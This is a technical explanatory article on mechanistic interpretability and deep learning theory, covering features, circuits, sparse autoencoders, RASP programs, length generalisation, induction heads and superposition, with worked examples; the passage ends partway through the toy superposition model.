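# Which mechanisms neural networks tend to learn, and how interpretability methods can use that knowledge

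## What learned structure means, and why interpretability methods must assume some

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Its designers choose the general form of the function and write a training procedure, which runs through examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. They don't choose the final weights, so a network that translates French or adds numbers uses a method its designers never wrote down. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to recover that method from the weights. Learned structure is whatever regularity there is to recover. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines structure as compressibility: a system has structure if a description of the process behind it takes fewer bits than a record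 of what it does.

### The parts of a network

A very small network is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. It receives two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and must output 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the logical function XOR). Two internal units, or neurons, suffice:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The constants in these lines are the weights, which stay the same for every input. The values of h₁ and h₂ are activations, which the network computes again for each input. When both inputs are on, the activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0, which is correct. The two neurons make up one layer. Larger networks stack many layers, each taking its input from the one before.

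Since h₂ is above zero only when both inputs are on, "both on" is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents and uses. The path from the inputs through h₂ to the output is a circuit, a set of connected parts that together do one identifiable job, which here is to cancel the count when it reaches two. If this account is right, holding h₂ at zero should change the output only when both inputs are on. This causal intervention does change that output from 0 to 2, and the other three cases stay the same.

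A weaker tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A probe trained only on h₁ would detect "both on" perfectly by checking whether h₁ exceeds 1.5, although the network makes its correction through h₂. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present in some place, but not whether the network uses it there. No probe could identify which single input was on, because the two cases produce identical activations.

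Language models are mostly transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, the residual stream, at each token position. Two kinds of component read from this vector and add to it. Attention heads move information between positions: each head computes how much weight a position should give to other positions, and brings over a mixture of what it finds there. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time and resemble the XOR network on a much larger scale. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

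h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), for k from 1 to ℓ,

where h₀ is the starting vector for the token and the formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation. The stream at any depth is thus a plain sum of everything that earlier components wrote to it.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an explanation in these terms must point to particular components or features, these must fit together into a circuit, and editing them must change the behaviour in the predicted way. The explanation holds only for a particular behaviour and set of examples. If the two inputs of the XOR network were never on together, h₂ would stay at zero, and "the output copies h₁" would be a complete explanation.

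### Why a network does not come divided into parts

Infinitely many sets of directions can add up to the same vector in the residual stream, and nothing in the network marks which set matters. Neurons were the natural units in the XOR example, but in language models a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network packs more features into a space than the space has dimensions.

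The architecture gives the individual coordinates of the residual stream no special role. If we rotate the vector and apply the matching rotation to every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the network computes exactly what it did before, layer normalisation aside. Barez and colleagues explain that the axes do have a meaning in the hidden neurons of an MLP layer, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. But an axis with a computational role need not represent a single human-readable concept.

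Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. Interpretability methods must assume some structure at the decomposition step, before there is anything to validate, and later validation only partly exposes a bad choice. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. Many different subnetworks reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single subnetwork had several consistent interpretations. Two rival algorithms each passed the intervention test with a perfect score at several locations. XOR has only four possible inputs, which constrain an explanation very little, so the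 number of rivals does not carry over to language models, but passing the test does not guarantee a unique explanation there either.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) takes this much further. It examines a test in which a researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables and finds a map from the network's activations to those variables. The researcher then copies one variable's value from one run of the network into another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the map may take any form, any network matches any algorithm under mild conditions (roughly, that the activations keep different inputs distinct and can still produce every output). In its experiments, the match reached 100% on randomly initialised language models, for a task that requires picking the right name to complete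 a sentence. Those models had learned nothing, so the match could only have come from the map's flexibility.

Restricting the map to linear functions removes the problem, but it also makes an assumption about how networks encode information. In the same experiments, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on, which hints that there is real structure to find.

Published work mostly leaves such claims unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the assumptions behind several methods. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, assumes that the copied components account for every causal path to the behaviour. Sparse dictionary methods assume that the dictionary they learn is the one the network itself uses. Studies that probe for a concept and then delete it assume that the concept is encoded in a few neurons or a small subspace. None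 of the ten papers in their main audit had a section setting out such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Lin and Liu picked the ten deliberately, so the count can't be used to estimate how common such sections are in the field. Their follow-up with thirty papers adds little, because its coders saw only titles and abstracts, which wouldn't contain such a section.

### The colour and shape example

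*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) shows how a reasonable assumption can lead an interpretability method to pick the wrong parts. In its example, a network represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. The network's later layers read colour and shape independently. In the simplest version, each object's activation vector is a colour direction plus a shape direction, so a red square is **r** + **s**.

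Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on these activations. This is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. With four dictionary entries, one solution is blue, red, square and circle, with two entries active for every object. Another is "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", with one entry active. Both reconstruct the activations exactly. The method favours few active entries, so it returns the four composed features, which leaves no separate entry for studying what the network does with red. Adjusting the strength of that preference probably does not help.

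Chughtai and Bushnaq draw a general distinction from this. Features of the activations are those that best account for the statistics of the activations, for instance by giving them the shortest description in bits. Features of the model are those the network computes with, and one way to identify them is to find the decomposition that makes the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. The two can differ even when no sparse method is used. Suppose the inputs x and y always fall on some complicated curve, but the network treats them as independent. The curve will be visible in the activations even though the network doesn't use it.

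Computation also produces variation in the activations that the next layer doesn't use. In another of their examples, ten neurons jointly approximate x². Only one direction in their ten-dimensional activation space matters to the next layer, and we can't distinguish it from the nine orthogonal directions by looking at the activations alone.

Readers of the post objected, among other things, that the factored form is visible in principle without looking at later layers. This is true of the simple version above, because the four vectors form a parallelogram and four unrelated vectors would not. The authors replied that the network may still ignore structure that is present in its activations. A later layer could respond to each of the four objects as a whole, and the activations would look the same.

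Another reader called the choice between "red square" and "red" moot, arguing that the network uses neither concept. The reader added that the composed entries lose nothing, because "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red and their combined influence on later layers equals that of red. The reply was that the same defence would justify stopping at the raw neurons, which also lose nothing, and that the whole job of a decomposition is to work out the features from what happens downstream. The objection is fair for four objects, but it weakens as attributes multiply. With six attributes of ten values each, sixty separate entries could replace a million composed ones, and adding up every composed entry that contains red stops being practical.

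Other readers pointed out that one can test a candidate feature by changing it and watching the output, and that sparse autoencoders sometimes do separate attributes. The authors accepted the second point and gave an example. If three features of each kind are active at once, there are nine active pairs but only six active single features, so the sparse method should prefer the single features. The network might still be using the pairs, however. The authors conceded less about interventions, because changing a direction merely close to the true feature would also affect the output. These arguments show that sparsity is an assumption about the network that the activations of one layer cannot confirm. They don't show that decomposing activations is hopeless, and the authors said they had no knockdown argument.

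### Three ways to supply the missing information

One of the three remedies Chughtai and Bushnaq propose is to guess in advance what form the computation takes and build it into the method. For the four objects, that would mean setting up the dictionary to find two attributes with two values each. The difficulty is that researchers need to know how networks organise their computation to choose the form, and they usually plan to find this out by decomposing activations and studying the result. They could avoid this circularity if they can learn the form from another source, such as theory or small networks whose task people fully understand.

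A second remedy is to use several layers together, for instance with a transcoder, a sparse replacement trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. A commenter showed why this may not be enough. If a layer only rotates a plane, and the data lie on a curve in that plane, a transcoder will still split the curve into segments before and after the rotation, even though the layer's computation doesn't depend on the curve. The researchers agreed that standard transcoders share this flaw. Gradients, which measure how sensitive later quantities are to each activation, look more promising in the toy case. A reader who tried the x² example found that analyzing gradients recovered the one direction that matters.

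The remaining remedy is to decompose the weights, which contain the entire computation. This takes a lot of compute because there are far more weights than activations. A commenter also objects in principle that someone who doesn't know what A and B are can learn nothing about safety from the weights of a classifier that separates them, and that this knowledge comes from the data. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a later method that tries to combine the weights with information from the data, by identifying each component of the weights through the activation features it reads or writes.

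### Four common assumptions

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, name four assumptions that guide interpretability research, often without anyone stating them:

- Linearity: features correspond to meaningful directions in activation space.
- Locality: features and circuits sit in particular subsets of a network's components.
- Sparsity: any one feature or circuit is active, or matters, on only a small fraction of inputs.
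- Compositionality: complex representations and computations arise from simpler, modular ones.

These four assumptions sometimes support different answers. In the coloured shapes example, linearity allows both dictionaries, since every entry in either is a direction. Sparsity selects the four composed features, while compositionality selects colour and shape. Locality would help only if we already knew which later components read colour. A method that adopts all four assumptions therefore still needs a rule for which takes priority when they conflict.

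Linearity has had the most scrutiny. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, that some concepts are represented as directions, from a strong version, that all concepts are best represented that way. They support the weak version with the success of linear probes and of steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations and its behaviour shifts accordingly. They cite many counterexamples to the strong version. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is more favourable to linearity, and reports no known case, as of 2025, of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly. The disagreement is partly about what counts as linear. A feature that needs a plane doesn't fit the one-direction definition, but it is linear under a definition that only requires a flat subspace.

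Simon and colleagues' list of open problems still includes how to define a feature formally and when each of the four assumptions holds.

### How orderly should one expect networks to be?

Researchers disagree about how much structure neural networks learn that humans can understand. *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), from the research company Conjecture, summarises discussions among people at several laboratories. The views range from expecting clearly identifiable features, circuits and larger recurring patterns to expecting complicated compressions of dense correlations in the world, which nobody can reduce to features that humans understand. Most researchers placed large transformers somewhere in between, and different networks and tasks may well fall at different points.

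Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field needs something near the orderly end to be true. They conjecture, in what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, and they hold that the project is intractable otherwise. Needing the conjecture to be true is no reason to think it is. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, take the opposite side and blame a flawed foundational assumption for what they regard as years of failure to explain AI behaviour. Even if today's networks are orderly, present techniques may not work on later ones. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its *Interpretability* research agenda that future systems may use concepts alien to people, or reason internally without writing out the steps, and that these techniques may then stop working.

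Evidence for the orderly view would be a description much shorter than the network that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on inputs not used to find the description. The same procedure should fail on an untrained network, a control that is hard to omit given the results of Sutter and colleagues. The evidence would be stronger if methods with different assumptions identified the same parts.

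Failed methods alone don't establish the dense view, because a method can fail on an orderly network by dividing it into the wrong parts. Better evidence would be that, under several quite different kinds of decomposition, accuracy improves only slowly as an explanation grows, with every added part contributing a little. Much of the existing evidence leaves unclear whether the network lacks structure or the method missed it. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This counts against the idea that sparse autoencoders recover the one true set of features. It could mean that there is no such set, or that the set exists and sparsity is the wrong rule for finding it.

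## Theory: what transformers can express and what training favours

Theory can suggest the form of a learned computation before anyone decomposes the trained network. Some results show which computations fit into a few attention and MLP layers, and which need a huge network or different weights for each input length. Others address which solution training favours among the many that fit the data. Most of these results are about which output a network gives for each input, and only some address the internal steps that produce it.

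### Programming languages for attention layers

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to the operations of a transformer. A RASP program takes in a sequence and returns one of the same length. Some instructions apply a function at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Others act like an attention head, using a rule to select which positions each position reads from and then averaging the values there. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't repeat a step as often as a long input might require.

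Finding the most frequent letter takes two instructions. Every position selects all positions so far and averages their letters, which gives the share of each letter, and the program outputs the letter with the largest share. This works at any length. Determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s (parity) is harder. The usual method uses a loop to read the bits in order and flip a stored value at each 1. The alternative is to add up all the bits at once and check whether the total is odd. But attention averages, so 500 and 501 ones in a string of 1,000 bits give 0.500 and 0.501. The layer that reads this number must therefore switch its answer at every step of 0.001, and the steps get smaller as the string gets longer.

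Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) objected in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that RASP also includes programs that a transformer could represent but would be unlikely to learn, such as ones that divide a position number by two. Their restricted version, RASP-L, keeps numbers small and lets a program compare positions or move by one, but allows no other arithmetic on positions.

C-RASP is a variant whose programs count the earlier positions where some condition holds, add and compare counts, and combine the true-or-false results. To check that brackets balance, a program checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and that the number of positions where closing brackets were ahead is zero. The second check has a count inside a count, so its depth is two. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved that a task has a C-RASP program of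 depth k exactly when a transformer with k layers can do it, provided the transformer has no position encodings and rounds its numbers to fixed precision except inside attention.

This fixes the number of layers but not how they represent the variables. The standard construction uses about two dimensions of width for each variable in the program, and *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) notes that representing variables as nearly orthogonal directions might require fewer.

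A compiler can also turn RASP programs into transformer weights, which gives researchers networks whose algorithms they know in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes collections of 121 and 86 such programs. The compiled networks are useful for checking an interpretability method, but they are not evidence about what training produces, because their structure comes from the compiler.

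### Do transformers generalise where a short program exists?

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer will probably generalise to inputs longer than those in training if three conditions hold. One set of weights must be able to solve the task at every length, the solution must be simple enough to write in RASP-L, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs. They suggest, as a rough model of why, that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set.

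They trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks. Four have short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent token, sorting, and copying a sequence with no repeated tokens. Models trained to copy sequences of up to 40 tokens copied sequences of 50 perfectly. On the most-frequent-token task, with 52 possible symbols, even models trained on inputs of at most 10 tokens reached a median accuracy of 50% at length 60. The researchers could not write a simple program for the other three tasks: addition, parity, and copying with repeated tokens. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were five tokens longer than in training.

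A failure to find a program doesn't prove that none exists, so Zhou and colleagues' experiments with modified tasks are better evidence. They labelled the positions in the parity task and had the model write down the running parity after each 1, so each step needed only a lookup and a flip. Most runs then generalised to length 50 once the training length passed 35. But writing out intermediate steps doesn't always help. For the most-frequent-token task, they designed steps that need a longer program than the original task does, and accuracy on longer inputs got worse.

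Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each n, the learner is given the correct output for every input up to length n/2 and picks a transformer that fits all of them and nearly minimises a penalty on depth, number of heads, precision, size of weights and attention between distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for all large enough n, the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length n. This is because the penalty leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one fails at some length, so long enough training inputs rule them all out. Real training uses only a sample of inputs and doesn't minimise this penalty, and the theorem doesn't estimate how long the training inputs must be. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With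 Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) covers an extension called C\*-RASP, whose guarantees also depend on an idealised learner.

In experiments by Huang and colleagues (2024), transformers behaved as the theory predicted on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. After training on lengths up to 50, transformers succeeded at lengths 101 to 150 on the 13 and failed on the four. Parity provably has no C-RASP program, and neither does the set of strings of a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b, although one bit of memory is enough to recognise that set. A task that is very simple for a person or a conventional computer may therefore not be simple for a transformer.

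The prediction about depth has also held up fairly well. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang tested it on strings of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aabbba, which has three blocks. In theory, k layers are enough to recognise strings of k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. Two-layer models scored 100% on four blocks and 51% on five, while three-layer models scored 100% on five and 37% on six. Ten layers should be enough for twelve blocks, but ten-layer models scored only 62%, so a model can fail to learn a solution that its architecture allows.

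Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found a procedure that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. The answer can differ for languages that look nearly identical. The language made of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order has a program, but the language made of ab and aabb doesn't. In the second language, "a" and "aab" both have one more a than b, but another a may follow only "a". Counting can't distinguish the two, because any number of ab blocks may have come before. In the first language, "b" and "bba" both have one more b than a, but the difference between the counts changes in the same way through every block that starts with b, so comparing two counts shows which half of the block the string is in.

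The researchers trained transformers on 125 languages at lengths up to 50. Whether a language was in C-RASP strongly predicted whether the transformers trained on it still worked at lengths up to 500. However, the procedure favoured good results. For each language, the researchers chose the configuration that did best on the longest test strings, tried up to 1,000 random starts until five had learned the training lengths, and plotted the best of the five. Huang and colleagues had also tuned their settings on lengths up to 100. The successes therefore show that training can reach a general solution, but are weaker evidence of how often it does. The failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this selection.

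*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a transformer may not learn a task even if a short program can solve it. A large transformer with random weights probably mixes a great many computations chaotically, and training may never isolate the right one. Architecture also affects what transformers can learn. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that transformers that reuse the same layers for a variable number of steps generalise better on parity, copying and addition.

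### An induction head, built by hand

The program for copying unique tokens relies on an induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. After A B … A, it predicts B. We can build one with two layers for the sequence A B C A. Suppose the residual stream has two slots at each position, one for the token itself and one, initially empty, for the token before it.

In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the previous position and copies its token into the empty slot. In the second layer, the head at the final position compares its own token, A, with the "previous token" slot at every position. A match scores 10 and anything else scores 0. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

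| Position | Token | Previous token | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | B | A | 10 | 0.99986 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.00005 |

Because the head attends almost entirely to position 2, it copies the token slot from there, and the model predicts B. In a trained network, the two slots would be subspaces of the residual stream instead of separate lists of numbers. The second head works only because the first has already written to the positions it reads.

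*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) points out that the name covers several slightly different functions. On A B A C A, the head above finds two matches and splits its prediction evenly between B and C. Huang and colleagues' formal version also predicts each token in proportion to how often it has followed A. Under other definitions, the head predicts only the token after the most recent match, which is C, so the attention scores must also favour recent positions.

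### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer transformer, no earlier layer has copied A into position 2, so the head's score there can depend on B and on the position number, but not on the neighbouring token. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer with h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision can solve the task on inputs of length n only if the product hmp grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows like the logarithm of n.

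The argument uses a game between two people. Alice holds k secret bits, and Bob wants the bit at one position of his choice. Only Alice may send a message, and she doesn't know which position he wants, so she must send at least k bits. Their inputs can be combined into a sequence that alternates Bob's symbols with Alice's bits. Bob's symbol is "?" before the bit he wants and 0 everywhere else, and the sequence ends with another "?". An induction head at the end would output the bit Bob wants. In a single layer, attention is a weighted average, so Alice can add up her share of it without knowing Bob's symbols. For each head she sends one averaged vector and one total weight, about hmp bits altogether. If a one-layer transformer solves the task, Bob can work out his bit from this message, so hmp can't be much smaller than k.

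The proof allows any function after the attention step, so using a larger MLP doesn't avoid the bound. The proof doesn't rule out a single layer that is big enough for a given input length. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that bounds of this kind trade off the number of heads against dimension and precision, and never show that some number of heads fails no matter how large the dimension and precision are.

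### Programs recovered from trained networks

None of this shows that a trained transformer contains the program that predicts its behaviour. Zhou and colleagues explicitly did not claim that it does, and called their conjecture phenomenological. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained transformers contain such programs by translating small ones back into programs.

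Their method first rewrites the network as a program with a variable for every path through the layers. It expresses those variables in terms of tokens and positions rather than the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. The resulting program can be enormous. The researchers then delete the parts that have little causal effect on the output, and replace the learned matrices with standard operations where they can. They count a translation as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it gives the same answer as the model at every scored position.

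Translation into programs succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a model generalised to longer inputs, and failed on the three where none did. Among formal languages, it succeeded on 9 of the 14 where a model generalised and on none of the other three. For the most-frequent-token task, the method reduced a four-layer model's program from 16,201,616 lines to three, and a one-layer model's program to an equivalent three lines. For copying unique tokens, it automatically found the two-step induction head.

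This is direct evidence about mechanism, although it comes from small models trained on one task each. The failures are harder to interpret. The method requires replacing layer normalisation with a linear operation, which tends to be possible in the models that generalise. Huang and colleagues also tried pruning the other models with normalisation left in place and had little success, so this requirement probably doesn't fully explain the failures. Those models might still have an orderly structure of some other form.

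A short program for a task need not be the only one. Two models that copy strings in which every pair of neighbouring tokens is unique yielded different programs. One program collects statistics about triples of tokens in an MLP layer, while the other uses only attention. For nested brackets, the model for depth four weighs opening and closing brackets equally in its average, while the models for depths two and twelve weigh them differently and correct for the difference later.

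### Simple functions and insensitive functions

Infinitely many functions fit any finite training set. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, which comes from the architecture, the optimiser and other details of training. UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* treats this as a safety question, because a model that behaves well on the training inputs may behave differently on new ones.

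One well-supported bias is toward simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025) studied networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, nearly all of which look random. But a network with randomly chosen weights computes a simple function far more often than we would get one by picking uniformly from all the functions. Mingard and colleagues argue that this preference is strong enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions, and that it explains why networks generalise well when the data also have simple structure. Starting from much larger random weights weakened the preference, and the networks then generalised worse.

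They measured simplicity by how far one can compress the list of 128 outputs. This measure depends only on the function, so two networks with the same outputs count as equally simple, even if one has a much more complicated internal computation. The result makes it more likely that a network's behaviour has a compact description, but does not guarantee that the network computes it in a compact way. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether deep learning minimises some precise kind of complexity and, if it does, whether sparse features and circuits would follow.

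Transformers also have a bias against sensitive functions. A function's sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. On 101 bits, parity has a sensitivity of 101 because every flip changes the output, but majority vote has a sensitivity of about 8 because a single flip changes the output only when the vote is nearly tied. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that on long inputs, transformers that compute highly sensitive functions occupy isolated points in the space of weights. Slightly different weights no longer compute the function, so training is unlikely to reach those points.

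This explains why parity stays difficult even at lengths where suitable weights exist. It is also consistent with the finding that writing out intermediate steps helps, since each step then depends on only a few symbols. The theorem implies that a transformer that computes parity in one pass must have finely tuned weights, but it doesn't identify which heads or neurons are involved.

### Learning in stages

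Deep linear networks show most clearly how a network can learn one part of a task before another. They have no nonlinear functions, so two layers compute W₂W₁x. The output is a linear function of the input, but learning is nonlinear because the weights multiply each other. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for learning with uncorrelated inputs and suitably aligned starting weights. In that case, the task splits into independent modes, each of which links an input pattern to an output pattern with strength s.

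For one mode, let a be the weight in the first layer and b the weight in the second. The network has learned u = ab of the mode, and its error is s − ab. Gradient descent in very small steps changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If the two start out equal, this gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u), and so u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

where u₀ is the starting value. Take two modes of strength 4 and 1, both starting at 0.01:

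| Time | Learned part of mode 4 | Learned part of mode 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 3.99 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

The network has almost finished learning the strong mode before it has learned a fifth of the weak one. With a single layer, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and both modes would reach half their strength at t = 0.69. The stages therefore come from multiplying layers, since each weight slows the other's growth while both are small.

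Midway through training, the product of the weight matrices therefore has essentially one active direction, although the task has two. This prediction about the network's internals holds only up to a rotation of the hidden layer, because the layer's coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Simon and colleagues report that smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier training all strengthen the tendency, and that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions first.

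The starting scale can also determine whether a network learns features at all. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they scale the output down, the weights must grow considerably and end up clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. The weights hardly move when they scale the output up, though the error still falls. Theorists call these the rich and lazy regimes. Falling error alone doesn't show which regime a network is in, but only the rich network has hidden neurons that correspond to parts of the task.

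### How induction heads form

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022), the standard account of induction heads in training, found that the heads appear within a short period early in training. In the same period, the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, and the loss curve has a visible bump. One-layer models show no such change. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each attention key also carried information from the preceding token, one-layer models improved as well. This agrees with Sanford and colleagues' proof, which assumes that a key depends only on its own token and position. For large models, the evidence linking the heads to the improvement was mostly that the two appeared together.

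*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh et al., 2024) examines the sudden change in small transformers on a synthetic task. Singh and colleagues fixed chosen activations throughout training to simulate one part of the circuit working from the start, then measured how quickly the rest developed. They identified three interacting parts, which roughly handle looking back one token, matching, and copying the answer. Each part is of little use without the others, which helps explain why the improvement comes late and suddenly. The linear network behaves similarly, because each weight learns slowly while the weight it multiplies is small. They also found that several induction heads form and that their effects add up, so removing one may not remove the behaviour.

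Theory and experiment agree unusually well on the mechanism for this task. The size bound rules out small one-layer models, the construction gives a two-layer circuit that works, and trained models contain that circuit. But the bound is equally consistent with other multi-layer solutions, so researchers had to inspect trained networks to find out which one they use.

### Why concepts might become directions

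Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer a derivation of the linearity assumption, also known as the linear representation hypothesis. A language model gives each possible next token a score, which is the dot product of a vector **f** for the context and a vector **g** for the token. Because the model then applies a softmax, the ratio of two probabilities has a simple form:

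log [P(queen) / P(king)] = **f** · (**g**(queen) − **g**(king)).

Suppose that the next token depends on a few hidden yes-or-no concepts, and that "queen" and "king" differ in only one of them, gender. In the simplest case, the ratio of their probabilities then depends only on what the context implies about gender. If we change the context from male to female and keep everything else the same, the dot product of **f** with the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors must change by a fixed amount. The same is true for "woman" and "man", or any other pair that differs only in gender.

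Equal dot products alone don't make the differences parallel. Jiang and colleagues show that gradient descent aligns them, because under this loss it tends toward solutions that separate the alternatives by the widest margin. Linear representations appeared when they trained models on data that fit the theory's assumptions, and some of the theory's predictions held in the language model LLaMA-2.

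The result applies to internal geometry only at the point where the model reads out its next token, and only for concepts that affect which token comes next. It gives no reason to expect directions for quantities that a middle layer computes and later layers use up, or for variables with many values, such as a date. Whether a network also represents independent variables in separate subspaces is a different question, which data with known hidden variables can test more directly.

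### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginning of a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe training much as physics describes motion, with equations for a few aggregate quantities instead of an account of every weight. They point to exactly solvable models, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, progress in explaining training settings, and regularities that recur across architectures and data.

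One of their examples is the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply the error rises on either side of a minimum. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature c, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. Once c exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In networks trained on the full dataset at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near it. Researchers can now explain much of why it stays there, but not why it rises. Another example is the theory of very wide networks, which engineers can use to rescale a model so that a learning rate tuned on a small version still works on a large one.

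Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. Some critics point out that decades of work have produced no such theory. Simon and colleagues reply that the networks worth explaining are recent and unusually easy to measure, and that other sciences took decades too. They accept that the systems theorists understand are primitive next to language models, but expect partial theories of single components to be useful first, as the rule for learning rates already is. To critics who would prefer a theory of data, they say the field needs both. To those who expect AI to work out the theory before people do, they reply that human oversight of AI needs a theory humans can read. They also predict that people working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs, though nothing in the theory supports that forecast.

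The most serious objection for interpretability is that equations for weights and losses are too detailed to explain what a model does. Simon and colleagues largely agree that learning mechanics can't provide that explanation by itself. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and hope that learning mechanics will explain how circuits form and when assumptions such as linearity and sparsity hold. They count singular learning theory, which studies training through the geometry of the loss, as a different route to the same goal. So far, though, the most accurate predictions of learning mechanics concern aggregates such as loss and curvature, which could all be the same in networks with very different circuits.

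## Superposition: holding and computing more features than there are neurons

If a network represents features as directions, a layer with m dimensions can fit only m of them at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can fit grows exponentially with m. In superposition, the network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more than m features. The features then interfere, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

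Features that share dimensions interfere little when they are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a few inputs. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in a thousand are active together on about one in a million. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two cases. If only one of two overlapping features is active, the readout of the other is slightly wrong, and a threshold can often remove the error. If both are active, they distort each other and a threshold doesn't help. For independent features that are active with probability p, the benefit of representing a feature grows in proportion to p, but the chance that two are active together grows only as p², so very rare features are worth adding even when they have to share dimensions.

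### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in small trained networks. Each network squeezes n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU(z) is max(0, z), the same function as in the XOR network. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction for feature i. The inputs are synthetic. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

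L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

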